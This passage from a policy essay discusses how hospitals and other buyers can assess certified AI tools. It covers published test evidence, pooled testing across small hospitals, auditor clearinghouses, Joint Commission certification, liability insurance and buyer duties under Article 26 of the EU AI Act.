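**Published evidence.** A hospital learns very little from a "pass" alone about which tests it still needs. It learns more if the certifier also publishes the software version, the alert threshold and the results by site and age group. For example, a hospital with many patients over 80 might find that the score caught 80% of deteriorations overall, but that few of the cases involved people of that age. It could then concentrate its own testing on that group.

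Certifiers may have a legal reason to publish less. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes a commenter's view that audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question if auditors can be liable for false assurance. A simple verdict can be useful. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) observes that a clear failure can trigger a required repair or keep a product off the market. The certifier could give a yes-or-no verdict on each requirement and publish the measurements separately, without promising that they will hold at other hospitals.

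Letting buyers read the measurements would let competitors read them too, which would weaken one of the attractions that Papakonstantinou and colleagues see in certification. That drawback is acceptable for accuracy figures, because buyers need them. But the certifier should keep details of a security weakness confidential at least until the provider has fixed it.

**Pooled testing.** Small hospitals can overcome their shortage of cases by testing together. If eight hospitals each admit 1,500 patients a year and 5% of them deteriorate, the group will see 600 cases in a year. Measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 246 cases, which the group will reach in about five months. One hospital alone would need more than three years.

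After a full year, the group could measure its overall sensitivity to within about three percentage points, but each hospital would know its own only to within about nine. If the score caught 80% of cases at seven hospitals, the group would probably notice a rate of 60% at the eighth, but it usually couldn't distinguish a rate of 72% from chance variation. Pooling therefore works best for hospitals with similar patients and routines, and the group should always report each hospital's result as well as the total.

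The hospitals would need a common definition of deterioration and the provider's permission to share results. They could also jointly pay an assessor to interview staff on a few of their wards, using a rubric like the one from Kim and colleagues.

Paying for the test is harder to organise, because a ninth hospital could wait for the group to publish and pay nothing. If enough hospitals waited, nobody would run the test. A purchasing group could solve this by adding a small charge to every contract it negotiates. Eight hospitals buying together would also have a better chance of getting a silent trial than a single 25-bed hospital.

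**A clearinghouse.** The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes instead that AI companies pay fees into a pool that finances accredited auditors. A federal clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each job, so companies would no longer choose their own, which was also one of the changes in the Gujarat experiment.

But the fee would be voluntary, so a company that expected to fail could stay out. Buyers could reduce this problem by refusing products from companies that did not take part. The memo is mainly about AI models and their developers, but the same method could also work for hiring tools, whose buyers rarely know how a provider picked its auditor.

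### Certifying the hospital instead of the product

A recent US scheme certifies the buyer. In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025), an independent organisation that sets healthcare standards, announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians. The two issued guidance that September. CHAI later published governance playbooks, and the Joint Commission launched a certification in the responsible use of AI.

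The Joint Commission's AI certification for healthcare organizations is voluntary and covers areas such as governance, data management, reducing bias and monitoring. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* notes that the certification does not validate individual products, and the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman adds that it does not judge which uses are appropriate. It is much like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the hospital.

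Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital network in New Jersey, announced in July 2026 that it was the first U.S. health system to earn the certificate. It says it evaluates and monitors its AI tools for safety, performance, risks and possible bias. Because the first certificate is so recent, it is too early to tell whether certified hospitals buy better software or notice bad updates sooner.

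The scheme does address a weakness of provider certificates, which don't cover whether a hospital has anyone to receive update notices or investigate a sudden rise in alerts. Someone reviewing the hospital's procedures can ask who does these jobs and look for evidence that they have done them.

Small hospitals may find it harder to benefit. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the programme is open to critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said the guidance should be usable by hospitals "no matter their resource level" (CHAI, 2025). A playbook can save such a hospital from writing its own policy, but it can't supply an analyst or several thousand patient records, so the hospital may still need a pooled test to carry out the playbook.

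### Tying the verdict to insurance

A certifier that charges a flat fee may lose some reputation if it passes a bad product, but an insurer has to pay claims. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, University of Houston law professor Weil (2026) uses this difference to argue for compulsory liability insurance for frontier AI developers. Weil thinks certifiers have a reason to lower their standards when developers choose and pay them, whereas insurers would be risking their own capital on their assessments.

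Suppose an insurer thinks a hiring tool has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 million claim. It has to charge at least $50,000 a year to cover the expected loss. If the true chance is 4%, the expected loss is $200,000, and the insurer loses an average of $150,000 a year at that price. The insurer therefore has good reason to pay for a proper test before offering a policy, and to charge less when a provider fixes a fault.

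Similarly, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with certification against AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). A buyer should ask whom the policy covers, which harms it excludes and how much it will pay. An insurer can also protect itself by excluding a risk it does not understand, which leaves it no reason to test for that risk.

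Insurance gives the insurer a reason to prevent only the harms that lead to claims. A nurse will probably never know that a biased tool ranked their application last, and a tool's failure to detect a patient's deterioration may look like ordinary misfortune. An insurer whose policy limits its losses to $10 million also has the same direct stake in preventing a $10 million accident as a $1 billion one, which is a serious problem for frontier models.

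Connecticut links certification to liability differently. The Institute for Law & AI's version of Weil's essay describes a state pilot in which certification by an approved IVO would help a company in court without fully shielding it. If the certificate is wrong, an injured person may find it harder to win compensation. Insurance does not make the case easier to win, but it means someone can pay if the person wins.

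### What the buyer still has to do under Article 26

In the EU, a buyer keeps its legal duties even when a system is certified. Article 26 of the AI Act sets duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, and these apply whether the provider assessed the system itself or had a notified body do it. For hiring tools, they start in December 2027, as do the providers' duties.

| Duty | What a hospital with a hiring tool must do | How a certificate could help |
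|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Use the tool only as the instructions allow | An assessor may have checked that the instructions are clear |
| Provide human oversight | Give the job to trained recruiters with the authority to overrule the ranking | It can confirm that the tool lets them do so |
| Use suitable input data, where the buyer controls the data | Make sure the applicants' records are relevant and sufficiently representative | It can describe the data the tool needs |
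| Monitor the system | Watch how the tool works, and report risks and serious incidents | It can provide test results for comparison |
| Keep logs that are under the buyer's control | Store them for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | It can confirm that the tool produces them |
| Inform people | Tell applicants that the hospital uses the tool | It does not help |

A hospital that uses AI to manage its own staff, for example to choose people for promotion, must also inform the affected workers and their representatives beforehand. Companies that breach Article 26 face the same maximum fines as providers.

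The monitoring duty matters most for the division of work. If the hospital has reason to think that using the tool as instructed could put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and stop using the tool, without waiting for the certifier to reconsider. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

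A hospital that tests carefully is more likely to find something it has to report. Suppose it discovers that its tool ranks nurses trained abroad far below equally qualified local ones. It may have to suspend the tool during a recruitment campaign, while a hospital that did not test keeps using its own. The duty to monitor is supposed to prevent hospitals from benefiting in this way from not looking. But the Act requires buyers to monitor on the basis of the provider's instructions, so vague instructions can lead to very little monitoring.

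Certifiers could check that the instructions tell buyers what to measure, how often, and what result should cause concern. The hospital can set out the provider's duties in its contract. The compliance checklist *Future Proof The Authority Stack* recommends having the provider commit in writing to reporting incidents at its end too. This would let a hospital learn about a fault found elsewhere before it affected the hospital's own applicants.
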